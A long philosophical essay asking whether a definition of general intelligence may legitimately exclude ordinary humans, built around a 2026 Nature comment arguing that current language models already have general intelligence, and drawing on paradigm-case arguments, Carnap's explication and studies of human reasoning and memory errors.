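# Whether a Definition of General Intelligence May Exclude Ordinary Humans

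## The claim and the terms it uses

General intelligence is, roughly, competence across many kinds of cognitive task, as opposed to skill in one of them. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how much competence it takes and over how many tasks, and a definition can require so much that people don't meet it. Marie Curie, for example, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911, the latter for work that included the discovery of radium and polonium, according to the Nobel Foundation's page *Marie Curie*. But she was not an expert in number theory, the study of whole numbers, so a definition that demands expertise in every field implies that she lacked general intelligence. It also excludes number theorists, who as a rule know little about isolating radium. One can reject the definition for this reason, or accept it and conclude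 that no human has ever been generally intelligent.

### The Nature comment

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) gave the dispute its current form in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an invited opinion piece that Nature published that February. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher of science, Mikhail Belkin works on the theory of machine learning, Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks works across data science, philosophy and policy. Erika Johnson, writing about the piece for the University of California, places all four at UC San Diego, but the philosophy news site Daily Nous places Danks at the University of Virginia in its post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

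They aimed to show that current large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and produce text in reply, already have general intelligence. Johnson quotes Chen's conditional statement of the conclusion: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." The authors sort the evidence into tiers, with adequate conversation at the bottom, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields above it and revolutionary scientific discovery at the top. They hold that the best models have reached the middle tier. But they first have to define general intelligence, and that part of their argument is separable from the rest, so someone who thinks language models fall well short of general intelligence could still accept the definition.

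Chen and colleagues begin with a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. On their more careful working account, a system has general intelligence when its cognitive abilities have sufficient breadth and depth. They use paradigm cases to show what counts as sufficient. A paradigm case is an example so clear that it helps to fix what a word means. A ripe tomato is a paradigm case of red. Anybody who denied that it was red would misunderstand the word, even though nobody can say exactly where red becomes orange. Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence and treat them as its paradigm case, and a pocket calculator as a clear case of something that lacks it. Daily Nous quotes them as saying that there is no "bright line" test for the cases in between and that any exact threshold is arbitrary.

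They then name four features that they think general intelligence does not require. The first is perfection, meaning flawless or unsurpassable performance within a domain, since few people have perfect knowledge even of their own speciality. The second is universality, or complete breadth, since no individual can do every cognitive task. The third is human similarity, meaning likeness to people in mechanism, culture, body or profile of abilities, because they regard the human brain as only one possible cognitive architecture. The fourth is superintelligence, meaning performance far above that of humans in almost all areas.

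### Three uses of "general intelligence"

Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase "general intelligence", which has separate histories in psychology, in the study of animals and minds, and in computer science.

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to a statistical finding. Early in the history of mental testing, Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one cognitive test usually did well on others. From the correlations between tests, he derived a single hidden variable, the g factor, that explains much of the difference between people's scores. According to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, g typically explains around 40% of the variation in task performance, and a g factor has also been reported in non-human primates, mice, dogs and some birds.

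The g factor, though, is a feature of the population tested and does not measure how general any one agent is, as Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) point out in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. If everybody scored exactly alike on every test, there would be no differences to explain and so no g factor, yet each person could be just as capable as before. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) make a related point, arguing that biologists cannot use the statistic to draw conclusions about the evolution of a mental trait. Researchers also dispute whether g reflects any single thing in the head. Either way, g is poorly suited to deciding who has general intelligence, because it has no pass mark and even the lowest scorers have a place on the scale.

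Students of animal behaviour and philosophers of mind more often use "general intelligence" to mean a capacity of an individual. Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, in *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019), define it as the ability to apply the same mental resources to many different tasks. They contrast this with AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go at championship level but could not apply what it had learned to anything else. They say a human is more intelligent than AlphaGo because humans can use their information-processing capacities for a vastly broader set of tasks, not because of faster processing or better arithmetic. They find much of the same versatility in animals, including bees, migratory birds and the crow family.

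It is easy to confuse this capacity with the g factor. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* first describes general intelligence as a construct that includes reasoning ability and behavioural flexibility, and a few lines later introduces the g factor as the usual way to detect it. The claim that flexible animals tend to score well across a battery of tests is empirical and could turn out false, and it is no reason to treat the capacity and the g factor as the same thing.

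In artificial intelligence, the phrase "general intelligence" usually appears as part of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which means a machine that has general intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and are usable wherever human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg independently coined the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's description, which does not use humans as a standard, requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, success in solving complex problems of various kinds in various settings, and the ability to learn to handle problems that were unknown to the system when it was made.

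Most later definitions again use humans as the standard, but they differ over which human. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a machine to match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The standard is explicitly not the combined knowledge of all well-educated adults, which would be superhuman. Yet the paper's sample questions include the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of the Guardian Council in Iran, and plenty of well-educated adults would miss both. In this dispute, an ordinary human is a single typical adult, neither an expert in everything nor a group. Such a person might not get full marks under the paper's definition.

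Two replies to the Nature comment object to its use of "AGI". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining the term. They say AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments, with transfer to unfamiliar problems, and that good results on a fixed set of tests were never enough. That older meaning is close to what Shevlin and colleagues describe in animals. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short blog post, objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", although many people use "AGI" interchangeably with "superintelligence". To readers who use it that way, the claim that general intelligence does not require superintelligence will sound like a contradiction, although the claim is about "general intelligence", a different term. The post also doubts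 that human-level intelligence is one thing, and calls it a "grab bag of abilities".

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The claim that general intelligence does not require perfection means that perfection is not a necessary condition for it. A necessary condition is one that a thing must meet to fall under a definition, and a sufficient condition is one that is enough by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as examples of necessary conditions for human life. They are not sufficient, since a planet could have both and no people. Its example of a condition that is both necessary and sufficient is the traditional definition of a Cockney as someone born within the sound of Bow Bells, the bells of a London church.

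To say that F is necessary for general intelligence is to say that nothing without F has it, so a single agreed case of general intelligence without F refutes the claim. The claim that F is sufficient is open to the opposite counterexample, something that has F but is plainly not intelligent.

If superhuman skill at arithmetic were sufficient for general intelligence, a pocket calculator would be generally intelligent. Hardly anybody thinks it is, so that proposal fails. If a grasp of calculus were necessary, a seven-year-old who knows no calculus would not be generally intelligent. One must either accept that conclusion or reject the proposal, and logic alone does not settle which. The exclusion argument holds that a definition of general intelligence fails if ordinary humans do not meet it. It is an argument for rejecting the proposal, and it needs its own premises.

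This method is hard to apply to human similarity because every human is similar to humans, so none can be a counterexample. A counterexample would have to be a different kind of mind.

Some criticism of the comment also concerns sufficient conditions, and some concerns necessary ones. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, writing under the Daily Nous post, objects that doing the sort of tasks Alan Turing imagined for his test is not sufficient for intelligence. A large enough look-up table, a stored list that pairs every possible typed input with a suitable output, could do any of them without being in the least intelligent. Maudlin and Chen and colleagues could both be right, since their claim is that perfection is unnecessary. In the same discussion, Will Conner suggests an additional necessary condition for general intelligence, the ability to form new goals in novel situations and pursue them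 adaptively.

Chen and colleagues use "sufficient" to mean enough breadth and depth, not to name a logically sufficient condition.

### Breadth and depth

Breadth is the range of domains in which a system is competent, and depth is how well it performs within a domain. Johnson gives the comment's list of domains as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks, and describes depth as strong performance rather than superficial engagement. The calculator has extraordinary depth and almost no breadth. The child can hold a conversation, find the way home, learn the rules of a new game, do simple sums and notice when a friend is sulking, but does most of these less well than an adult, and so has a lot of breadth with modest depth.

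Generality is harder to measure than it looks. Breadth depends on how one counts domains (is geometry a separate domain from algebra?), and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that regrouping the same test items can change which of two agents looks more general. They instead sort tasks by difficulty, plot an agent's average success, ψ(h), against difficulty, h, and define its capability as the area under the curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(h)dh. Generality depends on the curve's shape. It is greatest when the agent solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it, so that the curve stays at its maximum and then drops straight to zero.

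An invented example can compare the calculator with the child. Suppose a test has ten domains of equal size, one of them arithmetic, and difficulty runs from 0 to 10. The calculator solves all the arithmetic at every level and nothing else, so its curve is flat at 0.1 and the area beneath it is 0.1 × 10 = 1. An idealised child who solves everything in all ten domains up to difficulty 1, and nothing harder, has an area of 1 × 1 = 1. They have the same capability, but the child is far more general. This result depends on the scale of difficulty, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scale has a prominent role in their approach.

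Researchers who want to grade machines have also mostly kept breadth and depth separate. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) score depth by comparison with people, and treat breadth as a separate question. At their top level, a system outperforms 100% of people. The version of their table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists calculator software as narrow, at Level 0, "No AI". Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that a choice between narrow and general is too coarse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out their alternative of five degrees of generality, in which the fourth covers most human cognitive domains and the fifth covers every human cognitive task in all domains.

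A required level of depth also becomes harder to reach as a definition covers more faculties. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, on ten faculties such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. One profile they describe, though not as a definition of general intelligence, is a system that scores above the sample's median on all ten. About half of the people in the sample beat the median on any given faculty, but far fewer beat it on all ten. If the ten scores were independent of one another, the share would be 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The scores are in fact correlated, a pattern that the g factor summarizes, and this raises the share. But even if scores followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, the share would be only 1 in 11, and a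 definition that used this profile as its threshold would exclude about nine adults in ten.

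## The argument that a definition must not exclude ordinary humans

Chen and colleagues reject demanding definitions of general intelligence because people do not meet them. Their objection has four premises, in which D is the definition they reject and R is something D requires, such as expertise in every field.

1. Ordinary humans have general intelligence.
2. A correct definition of general intelligence applies to everything that has general intelligence.
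3. D applies only to things that have R.
4. Ordinary humans lack R.

It follows that D is not a correct definition of general intelligence.

The argument is valid, meaning that if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true. Suppose D is correct, and consider an ordinary human, such as a bus driver. She has general intelligence (premise 1), so D applies to her (premise 2), so she has R (premise 3). But she lacks R (premise 4). This is a contradiction, so D is not correct. Anyone who wants to keep D has to reject at least one premise.

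### What supports the premises

Chen and colleagues assume premise 1 without arguing for it. In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points to the sentence where they do so: "We assume, as we think Turing would have done, that humans have general intelligence." They regard the contrary view as coherent but too remote from most discussion of AI to pursue. Easwaran is not convinced that Turing would have agreed. Turing defined universality exactly for computing machines: a universal machine can do whatever any other such machine can do, once it has a description of that machine. But Easwaran sees no clear sign that Turing applied this notion to intelligence. The premise doesn't depend on Turing's agreement, though. An adult who holds conversations, plans a week's meals, reads a map, follows a film and works out why the boiler has stopped is about as clear an example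 of competence across many kinds of task as anyone could give.

Premise 3 depends on how one reads the definition. Chen and colleagues begin with an informal one: a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Typical people pass if "a human" means one typical person, but nobody passes if it means any human at all, because the tasks then include both proving theorems in number theory and isolating radium. The forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* traces many excessive definitions of AGI to this second reading, which requires a machine to be able to do anything that any human can do. On that reading, the exclusion argument would refute the definition that Chen and colleagues start from.

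Premise 4 is a factual claim about people. It is easy to establish when R is expertise in every field, but harder when R is an ability to learn. Curie, for example, never became a number theorist, but she might have if she had tried.

### Testing a definition against clear cases

Premise 2 is based on the purpose of a definition. A definition of general intelligence should pick out the things that have it, so anything that has it and falls outside the definition is a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. For example, "the first President of the United States" is an extensionally adequate definition of George Washington, but it is not intensionally adequate, because somebody else could have been first. Ordinary humans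 actually exist, so a definition that wrongly excludes them is not even extensionally adequate. Chen and colleagues also appeal to imaginary aliens and oracles, but those cases bear only on intensional adequacy.

A definition of general intelligence can be tested before anyone knows what general intelligence is, as long as some cases are clear. People could tell gold from lead long before any chemist could define gold, and someone who can't define "dog" can still see that a definition excluding poodles is wrong.

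The example of gold also suggests an objection to the argument. Chemists discovered what gold is by studying the metal, and their results corrected some earlier judgements, such as those of prospectors who mistook pyrite for gold. Perhaps a science of intelligence could likewise discover that humans were never generally intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a definition reached by investigating the thing rather than the word a real definition. However, a chemist who rejected every sample would have nothing left to investigate. Similarly, a researcher who studies general intelligence mainly in humans can conclude that a few of her specimens were not genuine examples, but if she concludes that none were, it is hard to see what she has discovered the nature of.

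### Flew's bridegroom and Watkins's reply

In the mid-twentieth century, ordinary-language philosophers used clear cases more ambitiously, to argue that disputed things exist. They held that one should approach philosophical problems by looking closely at how people use the words in which they pose them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradigm Case Arguments*, Norman Malcolm gave the first explicit paradigm-case argument in 1942, in answer to philosophers who denied that space and time exist. Malcolm argued that they could not deny this without understanding expressions such as "to the left of" and "after", which nobody could come to understand without meeting actual instances. He concluded that the instances exist, and therefore that space and time do too.

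In the 1950s, Antony Flew extended the argument to free will. One can teach the meaning of "of his own free will" by describing a man who, under no social pressure, marries the girl he wants to marry. Flew concluded that, since such marriages are what the expression means, no argument could show that nobody ever acts of his own free will.

Watkins (1957), in *Farewell to the Paradigm-Case Argument*, objected that "miracle" has a meaning too, so by Flew's reasoning miracles must have happened, which Flew did not believe. A word can get its meaning from a verbal definition or from imagined cases, which leaves open whether it applies to anything real. The reputation of the paradigm-case argument never fully recovered. Oswald Hanfling, who had used it himself to defend free will, wrote that its detractors thought identifying something as a paradigm-case argument was enough to dismiss it.

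The exclusion argument resembles Flew's but claims less. According to the encyclopedia entry *Paradigm-Case Argument*, the older argument is distinctive in contending that facts about language entail the existence of clear cases. Chen and colleagues don't need that contention. It is in doubt whether anyone ever turned water into wine, but not whether bus drivers exist or roughly what they can do. Flew himself later restated his argument in two steps that resemble theirs: the marriages in his example do in fact take place, and they are paradigm cases of free action. The miracle objection applies to the first step, which nobody disputes in the case of humans.

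The second step is easier to dispute. John Passmore and David Papineau objected that people call the bridegroom free only because they assume that nothing caused his choice, and if that assumption is false, he isn't free. Likewise, people in a society that believes in miracles might explain the word "miracle" by pointing to their leader's sudden recovery from a grave illness. The recovery was real, but no spirit caused it, so it was not a miracle. In the same way, people may regard humans as generally intelligent only because they assume that humans can learn anything, and that assumption may be false.

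The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers Passmore and Papineau by asking for evidence that speakers make the assumption, and by checking whether it explains what they say, which it doesn't seem to. A man who marries for love and a man who marries at gunpoint both have causes for saying "I do", yet people call only one of them free. The assumption about unlimited learning doesn't seem to explain what people say either. Someone who learns that her brother will never follow a proof in topology, however long he tries, does not conclude that his intelligence is narrow, like a chess program's. This is an armchair judgement, and a survey of how people use the words could overturn it.

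Watkins closed with a dilemma that applies directly to the exclusion argument. Either the clear cases define the word or they only illustrate it. If smiling bridegrooms define "free", then "this bridegroom acted freely" is a tautology, which Watkins observed cannot be used to rebut anyone. If they only illustrate it, the statement is open to revision and the debate continues.

Suppose first that "general intelligence" just means the kind of competence that ordinary humans have. Premise 1 is then true by definition. This is less of a problem for Chen and colleagues than it was for Flew, who wanted to establish a fact about human action. Chen and colleagues want to show that a definition is wrong, and a truth about meaning is the right sort of premise for that. But opponents can reply that they use the term differently.

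Chen and colleagues treat humans as illustrations. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, quotes their remark that they use cases to "triangulate the contours of the concept" and do not stipulate a definition. Premise 1 could therefore turn out to be false. Watkins thought the same about "spy", since it is conceivable that everyone ever convicted of spying was innocent. But to show that, one would have to discover something new about what the convicts did. Someone who defines general intelligence as expertise in every field has discovered nothing new about people, and agrees with Chen and colleagues about what Curie knew and didn't know.

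The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Malcolm's example of this situation. Smith and Jones both see an animal clearly and agree on all its features. Smith calls it a fox. Jones admits that everyone calls such animals foxes but says the correct word is "wolf". It is enough to tell Jones that people don't call it a wolf.

Unlike "fox", which has a settled use, "general intelligence" has several. It is like the words that Watkins called theoretical, such as "cause" and "creativity", which nobody could learn just from having examples pointed out. An opponent of Chen and colleagues therefore has more freedom to define his term than Jones does, especially if he admits that he is departing from what others mean. How much more depends on what his definition is for.

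### Reporting, stipulating and explicating

Some definitions report how people already use a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these descriptive, and counts a lack of fit with existing usage as an objection to them. The exclusion argument applies fully to such definitions. If a definition is meant to describe what people mean by "general intelligence" but excludes everyone they apply the term to, it is wrong.

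A stipulative definition assigns a meaning and makes no claim to match earlier uses. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of "raimex", an invented word for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Nobody can object that this is not what "raimex" means. One can also stipulate a new meaning for an old expression, for instance by announcing that in a certain article "general intelligence" will mean expertise in every academic field. The exclusion argument then fails, because premise 1 uses the expression in its usual sense and D uses it in the new one. One can hold without contradiction that ordinary humans have general intelligence in the usual sense and lack it in the new sense. One could still object that the stipulation is useless or confusing.

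Most definitions that scientists propose fall in between. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that can do its work in some theory. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, sets out the four criteria by which Carnap judged the result:

- **Similarity.** One can use the new concept in place of the old one in the contexts that matter, although considerable differences are allowed.
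- **Exactness.** The new concept has explicit rules of use and is less vague than the old one.
- **Fruitfulness.** It allows many general statements, such as empirical laws.
- **Simplicity.** Its definition and the laws that contain it are simple. Carnap used this mainly to choose between candidates that did about equally well on the rest.

Carnap's stock example of explication is "fish". The everyday concept works well for fishmongers, but biologists replaced it with a narrower one, which Carnap called *piscis* and which applies, roughly, to cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates. Whales were clear cases of fish in the everyday sense, but the narrower concept excludes them. So an explication may exclude a clear case if the gain in fruitfulness is worth it, and pointing out the exclusion is not enough to refute it.

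But Brun notes that an explication of hardness that made diamonds soft would have failed. He suggests listing in advance some cases to which the new concept must apply and some to which it must not. For hardness, diamonds should count as harder than most minerals, and talcum as not hard at all. Chen and colleagues similarly treat humans as a case that general intelligence must cover and pocket calculators as one it must not. Excluding a few puzzling people might be like the biologist's excluding whales from fish, but excluding all people would be more like excluding cod, herring and trout as well.

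Even excluding every human would not automatically disqualify an explication, because how closely it must match the original concept depends on its purpose. Mathematicians have identified the number two with the set {{∅}} and also with the set {∅, {∅}}. These are different sets, so at least one of them is not what "two" referred to before, but either works for arithmetic. The exclusion argument therefore counts against an explication only to the extent that excluding humans defeats its purpose. If the purpose is to compare the minds of people, animals and machines, a concept with no human instances is of little use, since it puts every person in the same category as a calculator. If the purpose is to set engineers a distant target, such a concept might be useful.

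### Stricter standards and ideal expertise

Suppose someone openly stipulates that general intelligence is expertise in every field. The natural reply is that they are now talking about something else, which could be called ideal expertise. They can study it, and they may be right that it is more important. Physicists reason successfully about ideal gases, whose molecules take up no space and exert no forces on one another except when they collide. No real gas is exactly like this, but physicists keep the word "ideal" in the name, and nobody infers that air is not a gas.

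A writer who uses "general intelligence" to mean ideal expertise without saying so is likely to mislead readers. Arthur Danto conceded to Flew that in everyday talk "he married of his own free will" means little more than that no angry father was pointing a shotgun at him, but he dismissed that sense as irrelevant to the philosophical problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that a writer who uses an expression in an unusual sense should warn the reader, and that most writers on free will don't. Similarly, the claim that a system lacks ideal expertise implies nothing about whether it has the general intelligence that bus drivers have, but a reader who has not been warned will probably think it does.

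In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus defends a stricter standard for machines. He was answering Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had complained that some people wanted "to set the AGI bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass it". Marcus replied that humans are terrible at multiplying long numbers, yet he would never buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human, or even the best human. He expects a calculator to be right every time, and expects the same of AGI.

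This standard is obviously right for calculators, but its relevance to general intelligence is less obvious. Marcus grants that people are bad at long multiplication, so if general intelligence required being good at it, people would not have general intelligence. He could instead say that "AGI" names a kind of product with its own specification, and is not simply short for a machine that has general intelligence. Compound names do not always mean what their parts suggest, as a guinea pig is not a pig. The exclusion argument does not apply to a definition of AGI in this sense, since people were never candidates for being AGI. But then Marcus could not conclude from a machine's errors in arithmetic that it lacks the general intelligence people have.

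One commenter at Leiter Reports thinks somebody could reasonably set the bar at the peak of human intelligence. Another points out that computers have memory, data and energy that no person has, and proposes asking whether a machine does as well as a human would with the same energy and space. That is a reasonable question. It resembles asking whether someone is tall for a jockey, which is different from asking how tall he is and doesn't require changing what "tall" means.

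Legg has since given the standards separate names. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that a machine counts as "minimal AGI" once it can do the sorts of mental work that most people ordinarily do. "Full AGI" would have to cover the range of human thought, including rare feats such as composing a symphony or devising a new scientific theory. Hardly any person could do both, let alone everything else in the range. But the exclusion argument does not count against Legg's scheme, because he does not require full AGI for general intelligence.

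### How many people may a definition exclude?

Chen and colleagues direct their argument at definitions that exclude essentially all humans. The forum post applies the same argument to definitions that exclude *most* humans. A definition is wrong if it excludes even one person who has general intelligence. The number excluded still matters, because the more people a definition excludes, the less one has to assume about people to be sure that at least one of those excluded has general intelligence.

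Let e be the share of people whom a definition excludes and g the share who have general intelligence. If e + g is greater than 1, the two groups must overlap, so the definition excludes somebody who has general intelligence. When the definition excludes everyone, e is 1, and the argument needs only the very weak assumption that at least one human has general intelligence. If the profile from Burnell and colleagues, a score above the median on all ten faculties, were used as a definition, it would exclude 10 adults in 11 under the correlations assumed earlier. The argument would then require that more than 1 adult in 11 has general intelligence, which few people would dispute. But if a definition excludes only one person in twenty, we must either assume that more than 95% of people have general intelligence or find an excluded person whom everybody accepts as a clear case. The argument remains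 valid as the definition gets more lenient, but it gets weaker.

A typical adult is the safest case to use, because it would be absurd to say that such a person does not have enough general intelligence. A child of seven is nearly as good, since most people would readily call her generally intelligent. If she counts, then no definition can require the knowledge of a well-educated adult, which is the standard that Hendrycks and colleagues set for AGI. A defender of that standard could answer, without absurdity, that general intelligence comes in degrees and that the child does not have enough of it yet.

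Whether a definition of general intelligence may exclude a newborn depends on whether general intelligence is present competence or the capacity to acquire it. A newborn can do almost no cognitive tasks but will learn to do a great many, so she lacks general intelligence in the first sense but may well have it in the second. Chen and colleagues lean towards the first. In a passage quoted at Daily Nous, they remark that a chess master who needed ten years to reach mastery is just as good as one who needed a single year. Since one has to settle what general intelligence is before classifying the newborn, her case cannot be used to test definitions of it.

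Adults with severe cognitive impairments differ greatly from one another. David Duffy, also writing at Daily Nous, mentions the memory disorder Korsakoff's syndrome and does not think such deficits show that a person lacks general intelligence. That seems right for somebody who cannot remember this morning's conversation but can still reason, joke and play cards. Such a person is a fair, though contestable, counterexample to a definition that requires lasting new memories. Other people have impairments so profound that they use few or no words and need help with nearly every task. A definition that requires competence across many kinds of task will probably exclude them, and it is not wrong to do so. This judgement about their abilities has no bearing on what anyone owes them.

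A definition that counted every human being as generally intelligent would have strange results. It would have to either require so little competence that almost any animal qualified, or count everyone born human as generally intelligent, whatever they could do. Premise 1 therefore needs the word "ordinary", and a definition may exclude some humans without being wrong.

### What the argument cannot do

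The exclusion argument can only show that a proposed condition is not necessary for general intelligence. It does not establish a sufficient condition, so a definition could include ordinary humans and still apply to things that are not intelligent.

The argument also cannot rule out a requirement that ordinary humans meet, such as having had a childhood, however arbitrary the requirement seems. Only a non-human mind could be a counterexample to such a requirement, and it is harder to get people to agree about non-human minds. Chen and colleagues give the example of an alien that communicates only by radio, and say that people would consider it intelligent. Daniel Story replies at Daily Nous that the alien may be intelligent but lacks motor control, so it lacks general intelligence if that means being able to do what humans can do.

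When a definition contains several requirements, the argument removes only those that humans fail. If D requires both flawless arithmetic and the ability to form one's own goals, the bus driver's mistakes with long multiplication refute D, but they are no reason to drop the requirement about goals, which she meets. The argument also does not determine what should replace a removed requirement. "Expert in every field" could be replaced with "expert in one field", which includes Curie but excludes adults who are experts in nothing, or with "competent in most everyday matters", which includes both.

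## Whether general intelligence can require perfection

A demand for perfection can mean at least three things: infallibility (never making an error), unsurpassable mastery (reaching the highest possible level in a field), or reliability (being right at least some stated proportion of the time). A system can meet one of these demands without meeting another. A witness who answers only when she is certain, and otherwise says "I don't know", might never make an error while knowing very little. A forecaster who made the best possible use of every measurement would have unsurpassable mastery of weather forecasting, but some of her forecasts would still be wrong. A bus driver who gives the right change 99 times in 100 is reliable but not infallible.

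Chen and colleagues don't separate these demands. Johnson quotes Chen as rejecting the idea that AGI must be perfect, "knowing everything, solving every problem", which is a demand about breadth as much as depth. She also reports their complaint that industry leaders demand "perfect reliability" for commercial reasons. But perfect reliability is infallibility, and a definition without that requirement could still require a fair amount of reliability.

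The exclusion argument rules out requiring infallibility, since every adult makes mistakes. It also rules out requiring unsurpassable mastery. The world chess champion loses to chess programs, so even the champion hasn't reached the highest possible level at chess. In mathematics it isn't clear that there is a highest level, because there are always harder theorems to prove. Whether the argument rules out requiring reliability depends on the tasks and the success rate required, so one needs to know how often ordinary humans make mistakes on those tasks.

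### How often ordinary adults are wrong

The best-known evidence about reasoning comes from the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The right answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, since the rule allows consonants to have even numbers. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the 128 students Wason first tested got it right. Most chose either A and 4 (46%) or A alone (33%).

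Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 later experiments. Among participants who gave one of the four standard answers, 19% were right when the rule was arbitrary, and 29% when it concerned an everyday matter, such as which transport people take to which destination. When the task was to catch people who might be breaking a rule, such as a minimum age for drinking beer, 64% were right. These percentages leave out anyone who gave another answer, so they overstate how well people did. In one experiment with 351 people, only 20 chose exactly the right pair.

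Not everyone agrees that the usual answers are mistakes. *From is to ought, and back* explains that Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater think people hear the rule as a claim about probability, so that a vowel makes an even number likely. On that reading, turning over the 4 can be a sensible way to gather evidence. Wason had tried to rule out a different misreading, that even numbers also imply vowels. He used examples to explain to participants that they should not assume this, but very few then gave completely correct answers, according to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. This doesn't prove Oaksford and Chater wrong, and it would be unwise to rest the case for human error on the selection task alone.

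Memory provides other evidence. In 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tried to convince 24 students that they had once been lost in a shopping mall. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) describes the procedure. A relative of each student supplied three true stories from the student's childhood, confirmed that the student had not been lost in a mall at around age five, and gave details, such as where the family shopped, that made a fourth, invented story plausible. The student wrote down what she remembered of all four stories and then discussed them in two interviews. About a quarter of the students came to remember at least part of the invented event.

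A 2023 replication used 123 people, aged 18 to 57 according to *Unringing the bell*. Trained coders judged that 35% had a false memory, usually a partial one. Only 14% of participants said they remembered the event, while another 52% believed it had happened. Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin reanalysed the transcripts and argued that the true rate might be as low as 4%. About half of the supposed false memories included details that could have come from a real occasion of being lost. Defenders of the original result replied that genuine memories also mix up details from different events.

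A simpler experiment produces false memories more dependably. Participants study a list of related words, such as "bed", "tired" and "wake", and then say which words were on it. They often claim to remember "sleep", which was not on the list. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* reports that in some conditions people are as likely to recognize the missing word as the words they studied. Warning participants in advance weakens the effect but doesn't remove it, according to *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*.

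People also make mistakes about everyday situations. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 adults short everyday scenarios and asked them to choose the likelier of two completions, so guessing would score 50%. The average score was 71%. In one scenario, coffee is on the table and someone turns on the stove, and 79% of participants realized that the coffee would get colder. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% realized that the stew would get colder. Some participants may have assumed that the stove was mentioned because it mattered, in which case they misread the question more than they misunderstood heat. Inattention doesn't explain the results, because in a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again later, and some defended their wrong answers.

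People also make mistakes on puzzles that need no special knowledge. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the solver has to work out a hidden rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The average person in *H-ARC* (2024) solved 76% of one set of puzzles and 64% of another within three attempts per puzzle. For a harder version, described in *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, who succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts. They kept a puzzle for the scored part of the test only if at least two people had solved it, so humans can solve every puzzle there, but a typical person would not get full marks.

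Even a very reliable person will rarely complete a long test without a mistake. Someone with a 99% chance of getting each item right has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of a perfect score on 100 independent items, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) on 1,000 items. Real mistakes tend to cluster, for instance when someone is tired, which makes a perfect score more likely than this calculation suggests, but the chance of making no mistakes over a lifetime of judgements is still negligible. Requiring a perfect score would also make general intelligence depend on the length of the test, so someone who qualified after ten questions could be disqualified by continuing to a thousand.

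### Whether "intelligent" is like "flat"

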